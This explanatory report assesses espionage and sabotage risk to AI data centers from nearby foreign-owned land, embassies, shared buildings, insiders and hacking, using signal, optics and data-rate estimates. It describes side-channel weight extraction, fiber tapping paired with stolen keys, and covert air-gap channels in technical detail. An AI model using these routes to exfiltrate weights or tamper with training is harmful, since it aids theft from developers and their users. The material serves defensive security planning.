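# Foreign ownership, adversary presence and espionage risk near AI data centers

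## What a foreign presence near an AI compute site could expose

A compute site is a data center, or a campus of several, whose chips train advanced AI models or run them to answer requests. Training is the long computation that produces a model. The largest campuses draw a gigawatt of electricity or more, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor, according to *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, the 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

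A foreign company may own the field across the road from an AI compute site. A consulate may stand a few streets away, a Chinese factory may have built the power equipment, and an overseas fund may hold shares in the operator. Most of these ties are ordinary commerce and diplomacy, but a foreign intelligence service could use one to learn something from the site or to put itself in a position to damage it. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying by such services. US laws on the subject often single out "foreign adversaries", the countries that a given law names as hostile. Every list includes China, and the other names vary from law to law.

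### What the site holds

The most valuable thing on a compute site is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which are stored as files. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the limits its developer puts on its use. RAND, a US research institute, focused a 2024 report on the weights because they are the product of large investments in data, computing and research. A training site also holds multiple copies, because long training runs save checkpoints, snapshots from which the run can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out, so a thief could take one before training finishes.

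Training methods are harder to locate. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find this know-how spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and warn that some of it can be learned from a brief conversation or a look at a screen. A person near a site could do either without hacking. But much of the know-how is probably in the developer's offices, and a rural campus may employ few people who could reveal it.

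A site that runs models for the public also receives whatever its users type and upload. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for facilities that could withstand the most capable states, lists this data among the assets to protect, along with the weights and the algorithms. Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and badges that let staff in, matter mainly because they give access to everything else. The Foundation for American Innovation is particularly concerned about the management network, the layer of small controllers and software through which staff start, update and repair the machines, because an intruder there can spread across the whole cluster.

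The number and type of chips at a site indicate roughly how large a model the owner could train and how fast. Feith calls computing power China's main chokepoint in its AI competition with the United States, so Beijing would like to know the exact size of the American lead. Construction plans show where power, cooling and fiber lines enter the buildings and which rooms hold the chips. Some of this is already public in permit filings and satellite images, and a spy who only confirms it gains little.

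### Spying, sabotage and an unrelated accusation

Spying copies information without interrupting the site, so the owner may never notice, while sabotage stops the site or damages what it produces. Sabotage of AI can also be hard to notice. The Foundation for American Innovation lists, separately from theft, the risk that an attacker tampers with a training run so that the finished model is faulty.

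Data centers are also exposed to open physical attack. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert to developers, recounts that in March 2026 drones struck two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Disruption at data centers can also spread beyond the sites themselves. Feith describes how, on July 22, 2026, a routine fault on a power line in Northern Virginia made about 3,800 megawatts of data center load switch from the grid to backup generators within a short time, which caused swings in voltage and frequency as far away as Chicago. This was not an attack and no blackout followed, but the event shows what an attacker who controlled enough equipment could try to reproduce. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) adds that interruptions inside data centers can now put vital national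 functions at risk, because US government and defense systems increasingly run on AI.

One foothold can serve both espionage and sabotage, so an assessment can easily overlook sabotage. According to WilmerHale, US agencies warn that state-sponsored actors are placing themselves on critical infrastructure networks now so they can disrupt that infrastructure in a later crisis. These actors may steal nothing for years, so an assessor who asks only what a neighbor could copy will miss them. The assessor will also miss land that is useless for listening but adequate for launching drones. Feith cites Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 as a precedent for the drone threat. In that operation, trucks carried some 117 small drones deep into Russia to attack bombers at four airfields.

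In 2026, the investor Kevin O'Leary accused two Utah groups of opposing US data centers with Chinese funding, an allegation that involves neither spying nor sabotage. House Republicans broadened it into a claim of "strong evidence" of China-linked influence campaigns, according to *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026). The groups denied the allegation in *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026), and O'Leary later said he had "no evidence", as *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) recounts. *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (OpenAI, 2026) documents a covert Chinese operation that consisted of social media posts under false American identities, not payments to local groups.

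### How a worry about bases reached data centers

For most of the past century, a foreign intelligence service that wanted American secrets had to target the government. Feith notes that the most sensitive technology of the Cold War was in government laboratories, military facilities, classified programs and a fairly small defense industry. Rules about nearby land also suit military bases, because a base has a known boundary and a map can show how far away any parcel is.

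The early alarms were all about land near military bases. In 2015 a Chinese company bought a speedway near an Army depot in Utah. In Texas a Chinese army veteran turned real estate tycoon bought a wind farm in a border town near an Air Force base, and in 2021 the state responded by banning infrastructure deals with people tied to hostile governments. Fortune (2023) describes both cases and reports that critics, including members of Texas's Asian American community, say such laws punish immigrants who only want a house or a shop. Congress took alarm after a Chinese company bought land near the Air Force base at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 2021. WYSU's *China owns 380,000 acres of land in the U.S. Here's where* (2023) reports that lawmakers also feared Chinese control over food and energy supplies. That concern depends on how much land China holds, but the risk of spying depends on where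 the land is, so ten acres in the right place could matter more than ten thousand elsewhere.

The federal government responded by reviewing foreign property purchases within set distances of military bases. Stafford, Copp and Hussein (2023), in *US to control land sales to foreigners near 8 military bases*, reported a proposal to require foreign citizens and companies to get government approval before buying property within 100 miles of eight bases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign deals for national security risk, conducts the reviews. The Treasury expanded the list of covered installations again in November 2024, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

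In 2024 President Biden ordered the Chinese owners of a cryptocurrency mine, a type of data center, to sell their site within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming over concerns that it could be used for spying. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) starts from this case and argues that data centers have themselves become targets for spies because they hold model weights. Former officials made a similar argument to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026. One of them, Frank Cilluffo, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

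That is a plausible judgment about motive. Alongside it, the Defense One article describes the theft of data on military aircraft and the covert use of American models to improve Chinese ones, but it mentions no case of anyone spying on an AI data center from neighboring land. The older worry about land near military sites also remains. On July 31, 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno's office (2026) published his call for an investigation into a possible Chinese-linked land deal near the home of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

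### Owning, controlling, being there and collecting

Owning land near an AI compute site, controlling a business on that land, being physically present there and being able to collect intelligence are four separate conditions, and each can hold without the next. Public argument tends to go straight from the first to the last, from "a Chinese company owns it" to "China is listening". Control means the power to give the business orders. Collection requires a position, a tool and a skill that together yield something useful. The tool could be a camera with a clear view or a receiver for signals intelligence, which is the interception of radio, cable or other electronic signals.

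A land record with Chinese ties does not always indicate a Chinese business on the site. The Copper Courier looked up a parcel in Chandler, Arizona, whose recorded Chinese ties dated from a 1983 purchase, and found a housing subdivision with $400,000 condos and single-family homes worth close to $1 million. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Land Grab*, which argues for much tighter controls, notes that interests short of ownership can also raise security concerns; a lease is the obvious example.

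Foreign control of a business does not by itself put the owner's employees at its sites. The Chinese state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China holds a majority of Cirrus Aircraft, an American maker of small planes. When Cirrus tried to buy land near the airport at Provo, Utah, a new state law hindered the sale, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers seek crackdown on China-owned U.S. farmland*. The majority stake gives the parent company a say over what Cirrus does, but sending Chinese employees to Provo would take a further decision.

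Shah and Feldman write about colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one building. By their figures, it accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide. A Chinese company could rent a rack inches from one where an American company is training a model, without owning any land. To collect information, though, the tenant would still have to plant a device, swap a component or exploit a flaw in the shared software. Shah and Feldman explain how someone could do each of these but cite no case in which a tenant did.

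Foreign actors can also spy on a site without owning property nearby, or disable equipment without being present. In 2026 a Chinese national pleaded guilty after repeatedly photographing the perimeter, infrastructure and equipment of Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, the home of the B-2 stealth bomber. In 2024, during a commercial dispute, the Chinese manufacturer Deye remotely switched off power inverters it had sold abroad.

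Feith mentions a second case at Whiteman alongside the photographer's, but it rests on suspicion. Foreign owners bought a trailer park beside the base through a web of companies, and press reports and members of Congress linked those owners to people with alleged ties to Chinese intelligence. Missouri did act against the partnership that ran the park, but for violating company registration rules. The evidence behind the Wyoming order falls between the two cases because it is an official judgment about what could happen. In a statement quoted by CoStar News, the White House called the equipment on the site "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". Of the three, only the photographer's plea establishes that somebody gathered information.

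### A worked example and an order of work

Suppose a developer plans a 500-acre, one-gigawatt AI campus on private US land, 12 miles from a military base. A limited liability company (LLC) unknown in the county has just bought a parcel half a mile from the campus fence. The LLC belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, a Caribbean territory popular for holding companies, and that company belongs to Chinese nationals. Those nationals are the LLC's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

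The developer knows about only one of the four conditions, which is that Chinese nationals own the land. No business operates there yet, nobody has reported a person or an antenna on it, and it is unknown what anyone could pick up from there. The owners' nationality does not make them agents of the Chinese state. Neither does the offshore company, since investors from many countries use such companies for tax or privacy reasons. The developer has grounds to inquire, but the known facts do not establish espionage.

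The next steps are to establish what someone on the parcel could collect, who that person is, which law covers the purchase, and what remedy is left, in that order. Collection comes first because what can be collected from the parcel doesn't depend on who owns it. An unremarkable local owner can sell next year, or rent a shed to a stranger tomorrow. If the parcel offers no better view or reception than the public road beside it, Chinese ownership adds much less risk than it seems to. The law firm Perkins Coie's *National Security & Cross-Border Risk Checklist* (2026), written for data center projects, likewise includes the question of whether the developer has evaluated location risk independently of ownership structure.

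The parcel's half-mile distance from the campus affects what someone there could collect. If the campus is square, each side is about 0.9 miles long, so a chip hall in the middle would be nearly a mile from the parcel, and one along the near fence would be much closer. The parcel's 12-mile distance from the base matters legally, because federal review of land purchases developed around bases, and that distance may determine whether CFIUS can review the sale at all. A parcel could be harmless to the campus and still fall under review because of the base, or it could threaten the campus and fall outside review.

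Remedies come last because they depend on everything before them. Where a law applies, the government may be able to block the purchase, force a resale or attach conditions to it. Even where no law applies, the developer can buy the parcel from its new owners, move the sensitive halls to the far side of the campus, shield them, or report what it knows to the FBI. Some of those steps get expensive once the concrete is poured, so the best time for the inquiry is while the campus is still being planned.

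## What can be collected from nearby land and buildings

Someone on a parcel half a mile from an AI campus could try to listen to its radios, measure emissions from its power lines and equipment, reach a cable that crosses the neighboring land, film the gate, or get to know the staff. Radio traffic and video mostly reveal routines and equipment, while a cable can carry the data itself. Someone might also try to use an antenna to read a model's weights from the signals that chips emit as they run, but researchers have so far achieved only a small part of this, in a laboratory and from one meter away.

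### Radio links and the distance arithmetic

A radio signal weakens as it spreads out. With nothing in the way, the loss in decibels (dB) is

20 log₁₀(d) + 20 log₁₀(f) + 32.44

where d is the distance in kilometers and f the frequency in megahertz (MHz). The scale is logarithmic, so a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power and a loss of 20 dB leaves a hundredth. For Wi-Fi at 2,400 MHz the frequency term comes to 67.6. Half a mile is 0.805 km, which makes the distance term −1.9 and the total about 98 dB. Twelve miles is 19.3 km, which makes the distance term 25.7 and the total about 126 dB. A listener at 12 miles is 24 times farther away than one at half a mile, so the signal is 24², or 576, times weaker.

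| Distance | Loss at 450 MHz (handheld radio) | Loss at 2,400 MHz (Wi-Fi) | Weaker than at 100 meters by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 66 dB | 80 dB | – |
| Half a mile | 84 dB | 98 dB | 65 times |
| 12 miles | 111 dB | 126 dB | 37,000 times |

An ordinary Wi-Fi card can decode the slowest transmissions of a typical 100-milliwatt access point after a loss of roughly 110 dB. In open air, it could therefore receive them at the half-mile parcel, where the loss is 98 dB, but not at a property 12 miles away. A dish antenna can make up the difference. In 2007, engineers in Venezuela ran a Wi-Fi link over 382 kilometers between two high points, with a dish at each end.

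At 12 miles, the curve of the Earth is often a bigger obstacle than signal loss. The radio horizon in kilometers is about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. For a source 2 meters up, such as a guard's radio, and a 10-meter antenna, that gives 4.12 × (1.41 + 3.16), or about 19 km, just short of 12 miles. Raising the antenna easily extends the range, since 11 meters is enough to reach 12 miles and a 30-meter mast would reach 28 km. Hills and trees, which the formula leaves out, often matter more.

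A wall that weakens a signal by 20 dB has the same effect as moving the listener ten times farther away, and 28 dB of shielding is equivalent to moving the listener from half a mile to 12 miles. Purpose-built shielded rooms weaken signals by 60 dB or more. Shielding a few rooms is usually much cheaper than buying all the fields within 12 miles.

A listener on a nearby parcel would learn fairly little from Wi-Fi. Modern Wi-Fi encrypts the content but leaves device addresses and the size and timing of transmissions visible, so the listener could count devices and learn when shifts change. Handheld radios are a bigger risk because guards and construction crews often carry unencrypted sets that transmit at several watts. Their conversations can reveal patrol times and which delivery is due at which gate. Encrypted radios fix this at modest cost.

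Microwave links between dishes on roofs or masts can carry a site's bulk data. The beam is narrow, so a listener has to be in it or close to its edge, but it continues for miles past the receiving dish. Encryption protects the content, and replacing the link with buried fiber removes the beam. Huawei equipment on cell towers near military bases has raised a similar fear of interception, though that concern is about who supplied the phone network's equipment rather than who owns the land. These links are unlikely to carry model weights during training, since the chips in a cluster exchange data over copper and fiber.

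In the worked example, the parcel gives almost no advantage to anyone who wants to listen to the base 12 miles away. A 10-meter antenna has a line of sight to an aircraft at 3,000 meters from about 240 km away, so thousands of other properties are as good for hearing the base's flights. The base's ground radios barely reach the parcel.

### What power lines and chips give off

Emanations are the unintended radio, electrical, acoustic or optical signals that equipment gives off. The crudest one at a large campus is the magnetic field around its power lines, which rises and falls with the current. A line delivering a gigawatt at 345 kilovolts carries about 1,700 amperes in each of its three conductors. A sensor on land beneath the line could therefore track the campus's total power consumption, revealing when a big training run starts, pauses or crashes, and roughly how many chips are working.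 It wouldn't reveal what the chips compute, because the line carries the combined load of many thousands of power supplies. On-site batteries blur the pattern, and satellites can pick up some of the same information from the heat of the cooling plant.

Researchers have gone much further with a single chip on a bench. A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the chip keeps the running sums in small memory cells. When a new sum overwrites an old one, some bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy, which shows up in the chip's power draw and the radio noise around it. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, calculate how many bits that guess would flip, and compare the result with measurements over many thousands of runs. The right guess should correlate best with the measurements. This technique, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks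 on encryption keys.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes BarraCUDA, an attack that extracted weights from a neural network running on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. The attackers had physical access to the device, knew the network's architecture and chose its inputs. They placed a probe close to the graphics processor and recorded its electromagnetic emissions about 15 million times over ten days.

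In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) cut that effort sharply and shifted to the specialized circuits that modern AI software relies on. With a probe directly over the chip of a newer Jetson, they extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network, using roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings. They chose inputs so that only one weight affected the computation at a time.

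Their other experiment is more relevant to spying from nearby. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 gaming card, and recorded the card's radio emissions with an antenna and a software-defined radio tuned to the chip's clock frequency. The antenna stood 25 centimeters away at first, then 100 centimeters away behind a pane of glass. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and looked for the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings from behind the glass, the correct value ranked first in one of the model's weight matrices, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. An attacker who didn't know the other weights might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the leak at a distance is "not yet practical".

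The distance formula suggests that the attack is far from working across a fence. Half a mile is 805 times as far as one meter, so the signal would be about 650,000 times weaker. When noise is much stronger than the signal, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to that loss, from 2 million to about 1.3 trillion. Collecting them at ten a second would take some 4,000 years, and the result would be as partial as the one on the bench. An antenna with a hundred times the gain would cut the time to about 40 years. These are rough estimates, and better statistical methods could shorten the time a good deal, as the progress from BarraCUDA to *Kraken* suggests.

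A live cluster is also much harder to attack than a chip on a test bench. The RTX 4090 experiment used a single chip that ran each input 500 times. A large site has thousands of identical chips running at similar frequencies, each holding a slice of the model, and an antenna outside would pick up all of them at once. The method also needs known inputs, but user requests arrive in mixed batches that the listener doesn't know. During training, the weights change at every step, so an attacker can't average over a million runs with the same weights. Parallel computation is an obstacle even inside one chip. In an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator, recovery worked only for filters with a single input and output channel, according to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026). Researchers are still working on recovering small parts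 of a model, and *Guess My Weight* (October 2026) presents an attack that recovers one weight from power measurements.

An eavesdropper would probably learn what sort of model is running, and how busy it is, long before learning its weights. Horvath and colleagues could tell from the radio signal how many tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) the card had generated, and larger batches took visibly longer. They also cite earlier work that recovered the architecture of image-recognition networks without being right next to the chip. *Energon* (2025) uses a chip's power draw and heat to get information about transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A tenant with a rack in the same colocation building would have conditions much closer to a laboratory's than someone in a nearby field.

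Horvath and colleagues judge that metal shielding would stop the leakage at a distance without any change to the software. Shielding does much less against someone who can touch the chip.

### Cables and ducts

Optical fiber gives off almost no signal, so a neighbor has to reach the cable to tap it. A parcel five miles away with the campus's main fiber duct running under it may therefore be a bigger risk than the field next to the fence. The parcel's owner could work on the duct for months, hidden by a shed or hedge, whereas a stranger who opened a roadside manhole would soon attract attention.

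If the operator encrypts traffic before it leaves the building, a neighbor who taps the fiber can learn only how much data moves and when. Otherwise the neighbor can read everything, which could include users' prompts or a model being sent to another site. In either case, the neighbor can also cut the line at the tap. Operators can watch for the small loss of light that a tap usually causes, run a second line along a different route, and negotiate the right to inspect the ducts. Unless they are filtered or removed, metal pipes and old copper wires can also conduct emanations out of a shielded room.

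The developer in the worked example should therefore compare the planned fiber routes with the parcel map before looking into anything else about the new neighbor. If a duct would cross the LLC's land, the developer should reroute it.

### Cameras and conversations

The smallest detail a lens can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength of light, times the distance, divided by the width of the lens. A lens 10 centimeters wide can resolve about 5 millimeters at half a mile and about 13 centimeters at 12 miles. On a cool, still morning, half a mile is close enough to read a license plate. When the ground heats up, shimmering air blurs the picture by several centimeters and makes plates hard to read. Badges and computer screens are unreadable in either case, but someone could still count trucks, crates and cooling units.

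Watching deliveries of racks and cooling equipment gives a fair idea of how much computing power a site is adding. Pictures of staff and their cars can identify people to approach later. Much of this is also visible from the public road, but someone watching from there can be told to leave, while a camera in a nearby barn can run every day for years. An earth bank, a belt of trees or an enclosed loading dock blocks most of the view, unless someone flies a drone over it.

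People can tell a foreign service things that antennas can't pick up, such as why a training run failed or which method fixed it. Employees can be approached from any distance. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned of two people using LinkedIn to make contacts at scale for the Chinese government, and of fake job advertisements that Chinese spies had posted to get information from British professionals. Arab News' *Britain’s MI5 spy service warns lawmakers of Chinese spy risk* reports thousands of suspicious advertisements. A foreign service could also use a nearby business, such as a bar or gym, whose owner would slowly get to know the night shift. The defenses are to brief staff, make it easy and unembarrassing to report a contact, and limit what each person knows.

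### What embassies and consulates have done

Police in the host country cannot enter diplomatic premises without permission, a legal protection that farms and shops lack, and governments have used it to eavesdrop. In the 1970s, US officials concluded that Soviet diplomats in Washington, New York and San Francisco were intercepting telephone calls sent between towers by microwave, and the government moved sensitive lines to buried cable. The best-documented rooftop collection is American. Files that former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the US hid listening posts in embassies and consulates, and press reports placed one on the roof of the Berlin embassy. German prosecutors investigated an allegation that the Americans had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but dropped the case in 2015 because they could not prove it in court.

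The case of the Chinese consulate in Houston is different because the accusations were about its contacts with people. The United States ordered China to close the consulate in July 2020, and about 60 officials had to leave. US officials told reporters that consulate staff had communicated directly with researchers at a Texas institution and "guided them on what information to collect" (CNN, 2020). They also described a network of individuals in more than 25 cities that the consulates supported. A Justice Department official said there would be few prosecutions, partly because of diplomatic immunity, so the central allegation was never tested in court. China called it "malicious slander" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020).

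In the year before China's Houston consulate closed, two Chinese citizens were convicted of trying to steal trade secrets in the city, according to Bloomberg's *Years of Chinese Espionage Prompted Consulate Closing, U.S. Says* (2020). A hacking indictment from the week of the closure had a victim in Texas, but China IPR's *The IP Theft Nexus in the Houston Consulate Closing* (2020) notes that it names nobody at the consulate. A former senior intelligence official quoted in Axios' *How the U.S.-China consulate closures could impact espionage* (2020) doubted that closing one consulate would deter Chinese spying inside the United States, since much of it runs through students, tourists and hackers. For a data center, the Houston allegations are a reason to consider which staff a consulate might contact, but they provide no evidence about collection by antenna.

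The antennas in Cuba are well documented, but who operates them is disputed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used satellite images to follow construction at Bejucal, south of Havana. By June 2026 its experts thought the new antennas there were finished and very probably working. They linked the site to Chinese intelligence but acknowledged that there is no conclusive public proof, according to 14ymedio's *Las antenas espías en Bejucal están listas* (2026). Diario de Cuba's *Una de las bases de espionaje ubicada en Cuba tiene nuevas antenas* (2026) reports that the new system could intercept radio transmissions over a wide range of frequencies and locate their sources. In July the State Department alleged that Cuba hosts three China-linked spy sites that monitor American military activity, according to Frontado's *US claims 3 China-linked spy sites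 in Cuba monitoring American military activity* (2026).

Bejucal, Cuba, is roughly 120 miles from Key West, far beyond the radio horizon of anything at ground level in Florida. A listening post there can pick up signals from aircraft and satellites, as well as shortwave, which bounces off the upper atmosphere, but not the Wi-Fi or guards' radios at a data center.

Shops and warehouses have a much thinner record, and even the order against the Wyoming cryptocurrency mine was about what its equipment could do.

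### Royal Mint Court

The planned Chinese embassy in London is the closest public parallel to a hostile neighbor beside a data cable. China bought the site, Royal Mint Court, in 2018 and applied for planning permission in 2024, according to the High Court's *Royal Mint Court Residents' Association v Secretary of State for Housing* (2026). The housing secretary granted permission on January 20, 2026. Telecommunications cables that serve the Wapping Telephone Exchange run close to or under the site, as Dingemans and Lieven (2026) accepted in an earlier ruling, also titled *Royal Mint Court Residents' Association v Secretary of State for Housing*.

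The Daily Telegraph reported that unredacted plans showed a "concealed chamber" beneath the proposed Chinese embassy. In the House of Commons, the shadow home secretary spoke of 208 secret rooms and a chamber one meter from the cables. The chamber's location is evidence that China would have an opportunity to interfere with the cables, but its purpose is inferred. Nobody has shown any interference, and the cables' owner and operator raised no concern during the planning process.

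On November 19, 2025, two months before the embassy received planning permission, Britain's home secretary approved secret protective measures that include making cables in the area more resilient. In court, the government's lawyer described the measures as a precaution against unlawful use of the embassy. The housing secretary didn't know they had been approved when he granted permission. The British government, rather than China, is paying for the measures.

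Keast-Butler and McCallum (2026), writing in *China Embassy at Royal Mint Court* as the heads of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and MI5, judged that the measures deal "acceptably" with the issues, including the cables. They thought it unrealistic to eliminate every risk from any foreign embassy, and irrational to try when so many other threats matter more. They also thought that replacing China's seven accredited sites in London with one should make security easier. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2026), which saw classified evidence, agreed that the concerns "can be satisfactorily mitigated" but criticized the process, because key reports lacked detail and officials prepared advice without some of the key facts.

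Critics doubt that mitigation will last. Matt Western, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, warned before the decision that the site would be very difficult to handle if relations with Beijing worsened. The Labour MP Sarah Champion challenged the government's reported assurance to the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that "no sensitive government data" passes through the cables. In the debate, she took this as a tacit admission that London's financial firms might be exposed (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The same concern would apply to a private AI company whose traffic used such a cable. Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, told the Commons that the measures protect sensitive data but declined to explain how, so outsiders cannot check whether they would work.

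On July 31, 2026, the High Court dismissed the residents' challenge. The judges examined whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. The residents said they would seek permission to appeal, according to New Vision's *UK court dismisses challenge against new Chinese embassy in London* (2026). Newtalk's *中國巨型使館建案獲英國法院放行 遇上訴暫無法動工* (2026) reported the next day that this kept construction from starting for now.

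On December 1 the government still called the embassy "proposed" in *Diplomatic Missions in the United Kingdom*, a statement by foreign office minister Winterton (2026). She reported that in May a Chinese embassy employee at the site allegedly brandished a stun baton at people who had climbed a security gate. The police asked to examine the object, the embassy refused to waive its immunity, and the police closed the investigation.

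## How much nearness adds to hacking and insiders

A foreign state targeting an AI compute site can hack in, recruit an employee or work from nearby land, and it will probably choose whichever method takes the least effort and is hardest to detect. How much a hostile neighbor adds to the risk therefore depends largely on how difficult the operator has made hacking and recruitment. The neighbor may matter little at a site that is easy to hack and more at one with no internet connection, so people who disagree about the risk can both be right if they have different sites in mind.

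### Thefts that needed no neighbor

One employee carried out the best-documented theft of American AI secrets using a personal cloud account. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from its network to his own account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and later founded his own AI company in China. The files described the hardware and software Google's data centers used to train large models, and included chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A neighbor with a good camera might have seen only outdoor equipment such as cooling units.

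In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it "a calculated breach of trust". In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft counts, though he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned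 his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. So far the courts have found that an insider stole trade secrets, but not that a state directed him.

Other known cases also involved people with access. Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to taking files from the company's self-driving car project as he prepared to join a Chinese carmaker. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. The first was of LLaMA, which Meta had sent to approved researchers. Mistral, a French developer, blamed the second on an employee of one of its customers.

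Hackers have reached AI companies from a distance too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Model weights may also be stored outside the data center. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI developers, says in the talk *Security* that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expects this to become rarer. A thief with access to one of those laptops wouldn't need land near the data center.

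The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about side-channel attacks, which extract a machine's secrets from its emissions. In a 2025 workshop with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that participants consistently ranked human intelligence first, including what employees reveal by saying too much at conferences.

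The public record is biased, though, because it includes only people who got caught. A thief whom a judge calls feeble tells us little about what a professional intelligence service can do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Some of those attacks may have used nearby premises, or all of them may have been remote hacks. The lack of a public case of a neighbor stealing from an AI data center is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

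### What a slow channel can carry

If an attacker has already put malicious software on a machine inside the campus that has no internet connection, the software could still signal to a nearby receiver by making the hardware emit radio waves or sound. Security researchers call this a covert channel, and RAND cites demonstrations that used a computer's speakers, disk cables and memory. Mordechai Guri, an Israeli researcher who built many such channels, got roughly 1 to 100 bits per second over a few meters with the cables and the memory.

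A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it would take about 250,000 years at 1 bit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Copying a 256-bit encryption key at 1 bit per second would take just over four minutes.

| What leaks | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
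| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | Under a second | Under a second |
| One page of text | 24,000 | 7 hours | 24 seconds | Under a second |
| 2,000 pages of text | 48 million | 18 months | 13 hours | 48 seconds |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 250 years | 93 days |

Each page is 3,000 characters of plain text, so the third row is roughly the amount Ding took. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the times for the weights. A thief might also take only part of the model, though RAND treats the usefulness of a partial copy as an open question. Neither change makes 1 bit per second practical, and a faint signal would need repeats to correct errors, which would slow the transfer.

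A slow nearby channel therefore threatens keys, passwords and short facts, such as the date a training run starts, much more than it threatens weights. RAND draws a similar distinction for side channels. Many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, but a stolen key could decrypt the weights or let a thief log in to reach them. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

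The key is useless without the encrypted data, which a neighbor could collect by tapping the fiber duct. An encrypted copy of the same trillion-parameter model crosses a 10-gigabit link in about 13 minutes, so a neighbor who had tapped the duct and held the right key could have the whole model that afternoon. Operators can make this much harder by changing keys for every transfer and storing them in dedicated hardware that never releases them.

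### What happens when the network closes

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where a remote hacker would find it very hard to steal model weights. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and it acknowledges contributions from security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The site has no connection to outside networks. The weights stay in an inner zone, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so even an undetected intruder couldn't get the weights out in a useful time.

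Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open. At about 25 kilobits per second, less than half the speed of an old dial-up modem, the trillion-parameter model would take ten years to copy out. At four bytes per token, that limit allows about 800 tokens per second for the entire zone, which might suit a research group but is far too few for a public chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly harm legitimate use.

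If the limit does work, hacking alone is no longer enough, and a capable state has to consider carrying out a drive, planting a device or recording the machines' emissions. Thiergart and colleagues prepare for all three. They call for radio shielding, power equipment that stops anyone from reading the machines' activity off the power line, and hardened, alarmed conduit around cables that leave the secure area, even when the traffic is encrypted. They also want the choice of site to take into account physical layers such as fences and controlled areas. Shah and Feldman make a related argument about tenants who share a building. In 2023, the US Air Force was concerned enough about nearness to object to a Chinese company's planned corn mill 12 miles from its Grand Forks base.

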